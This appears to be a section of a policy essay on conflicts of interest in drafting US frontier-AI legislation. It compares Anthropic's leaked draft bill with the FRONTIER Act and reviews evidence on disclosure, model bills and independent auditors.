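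The conflict would become sharper once the law was in force, because someone would have to write the minimum requirements for assessments. The people who know most about testing AI often work for organisations that might sell the tests. METR, for example, belongs to the NIST consortium, and supporters of the Illinois law have mentioned it as a possible auditor. An organisation in that position could help write a standard and later earn money by applying it. Officials would have less expert advice if they excluded such groups, but involving them makes it harder to tell whether a demanding requirement improves safety or mainly keeps out competitors.

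### Companies and Anthropic's draft

Company influence on a bill is often hard to trace. In May 2026, the ITI Institute, a non-profit whose parent is the technology industry's trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other firms. Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan published their June discussion draft, which the trade association praised. This timing, which Shaw (2026) sets out in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, is weak evidence that the trip affected the draft. The aides Shaw identifies worked for other members and for a committee, and four days is too short to write most of a 269-page text. The trip may have had more effect on how those offices received the draft.

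Anthropic's role in its own draft bill is much clearer. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it had been sharing the draft with lawmakers. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and three possible titles in brackets. The bill would put the Department of Commerce in charge of overseeing the most capable models.

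| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence from the government |
| Regular assessments | Every 180 days | At least every six months |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce asks it to | The commerce secretary, subject to later court review |
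| Length of first order | 45 days | Up to 45 days |
| Who can raise standards later | Congress | The under secretary, by writing rules |

Anthropic's draft would let the developer pay the evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. To suspend a model, Commerce would have to persuade the court that the model posed an imminent risk above California's thresholds for casualties or damage, from one of the draft's three listed causes. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

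These conditions were stricter than those Anthropic had publicly proposed. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 said that governments should be able to block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A significant risk need not be imminent, so a model that would probably help someone build a weapon within two years might meet the framework's standard but not the draft's.

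Safety advocates criticised the draft within days. Hashim reports that Bullock, who had worried about lenient auditors in Illinois, raised the same concern about evaluators who certify themselves. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed to the instructions for the court. The judge would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim also found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

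*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive by 20 October. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that congressional offices had wanted to see its framework in bill form and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped for. He defended the role of the courts on the grounds that officials could abuse the substantial power to halt a model. He said the thresholds came from California law, though it might be time to reconsider them. He also promised to revise the preemption language so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating how a developer shuts down a model.

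Cimino compared the court procedure with the one for urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that workplace-safety officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, and that a loss of control over AI might be impossible to reverse. He wanted the government to stop the model first and argue about it afterwards. He also doubted that the draft was only a translation exercise, because legislators learn what a company would accept from the text it circulates.

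Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a longer defence in December, answering a critic on social media. The full text appears in Chinese in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), an article on the news site 凤凰网. Amodei admitted that he had not read the draft. He said the company had never meant it as a serious attempt to pass a bill, and that he would have read every word twice if it had. He took responsibility for two mistakes: making the text look like a complete bill and making the preemption too broad. He was not sure that Anthropic would write new legislative text, and thought an informal framework might serve members better. This leaves Cimino's promise of revised wording in some doubt.

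Amodei also argued that having to go to court could make regulation stricter. He thought an agency with unlimited power to block models would face no pressure to work rigorously and might approve them too easily, while one that had to explain itself to a judge would prepare better. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but he gave no example of an agency that behaved this way. It also doesn't support every feature of the draft. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer challenge a final order in court, so officials would still have to justify their decision, but the model could be out of use in the meantime.

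Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, since a court procedure would protect it from decisions like the one that had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June. That does not make the procedure wrong, and Bullock had drawn a similar lesson from the case. The computation threshold, a tenth of California's, is harder to interpret. It would cover more models, which might help safety but could also burden Anthropic's competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted in June that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its lead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that social media users were asking in December whether the company's strategy might disadvantage open-source developers.

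### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Disclosing funding takes little effort and lets journalists investigate, but it does little by itself to correct bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to $24, perhaps because they felt the warning entitled them to exaggerate. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to correct for the bias. Congress's disclosure rules are also narrow, since witnesses at House hearings must report federal grants and money from foreign governments but not private donations.

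A public record of who supplied each bill's text would reveal how much legislators depend on outside drafters. In *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with model legislation. They found more than 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely from special-interest groups over eight years, and more than 2,100 of these became law. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that state legislators with less staff and experience relied more on model bills from a business-backed group. This suggests that money for legislative staff might reduce the dependence, which disclosure would only reveal.

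California's lists of official bill sponsors come closer to this kind of record than anything in Congress, but they don't show everyone who helped write a bill. According to 凤凰网, Amodei said that Anthropic, which was not an official sponsor of SB 53, had written an earlier, stronger draft that became one of the inputs to the bill. If he is right, a company that the law regulates helped to shape it and described its part publicly more than a year after the governor signed it. His account also suggests that companies did not only weaken the bill, although he says Wiener made compromises to win neutrality from at least one other large developer.

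Published comments help outsiders see who asked for what, although they don't give everyone equal influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules as businesses wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters. Businesses may simply have sent more useful technical comments. Nobody can run a similar test on the FRONTIER Act, because its sponsors did not say which group prompted which change.

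Sound theory supports competing drafts. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that a decision-maker can reach a good decision from biased sources if their interests are opposed and each can expose what the others leave out. For example, critics could quickly show how hard it would be to block a model under Anthropic's draft because they could compare it with the FRONTIER Act. However, they had Anthropic's draft only because someone leaked it. Competition also helps less when every drafter overlooks the same problem, or when the people a law affects cannot afford a lawyer to write their version.

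The best evidence concerns conflict-of-interest rules for auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, with industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

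The FRONTIER Act allows for repeat tests but leaves developers to choose and pay their IVOs. Congress could instead have the under secretary assign licensed IVOs at random and pay them from fees on developers. The effect might be smaller than in Gujarat, because checking a judgement about how an AI model might behave is much harder than measuring a chimney's emissions a second time. Random assignment would also achieve little if only two or three IVOs were licensed.

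The Gujarat rules cover auditors but not the people who write the law that auditors apply. Congress could extend the principle to drafters by barring any organisation that supplied text for the licensing provisions from holding a licence for the first few years. Former federal officials face a similar wait before they can lobby their old departments. The ban would remove one motive for self-serving drafting, but it might also discourage the few groups that know how to test these models from helping to write the rules.
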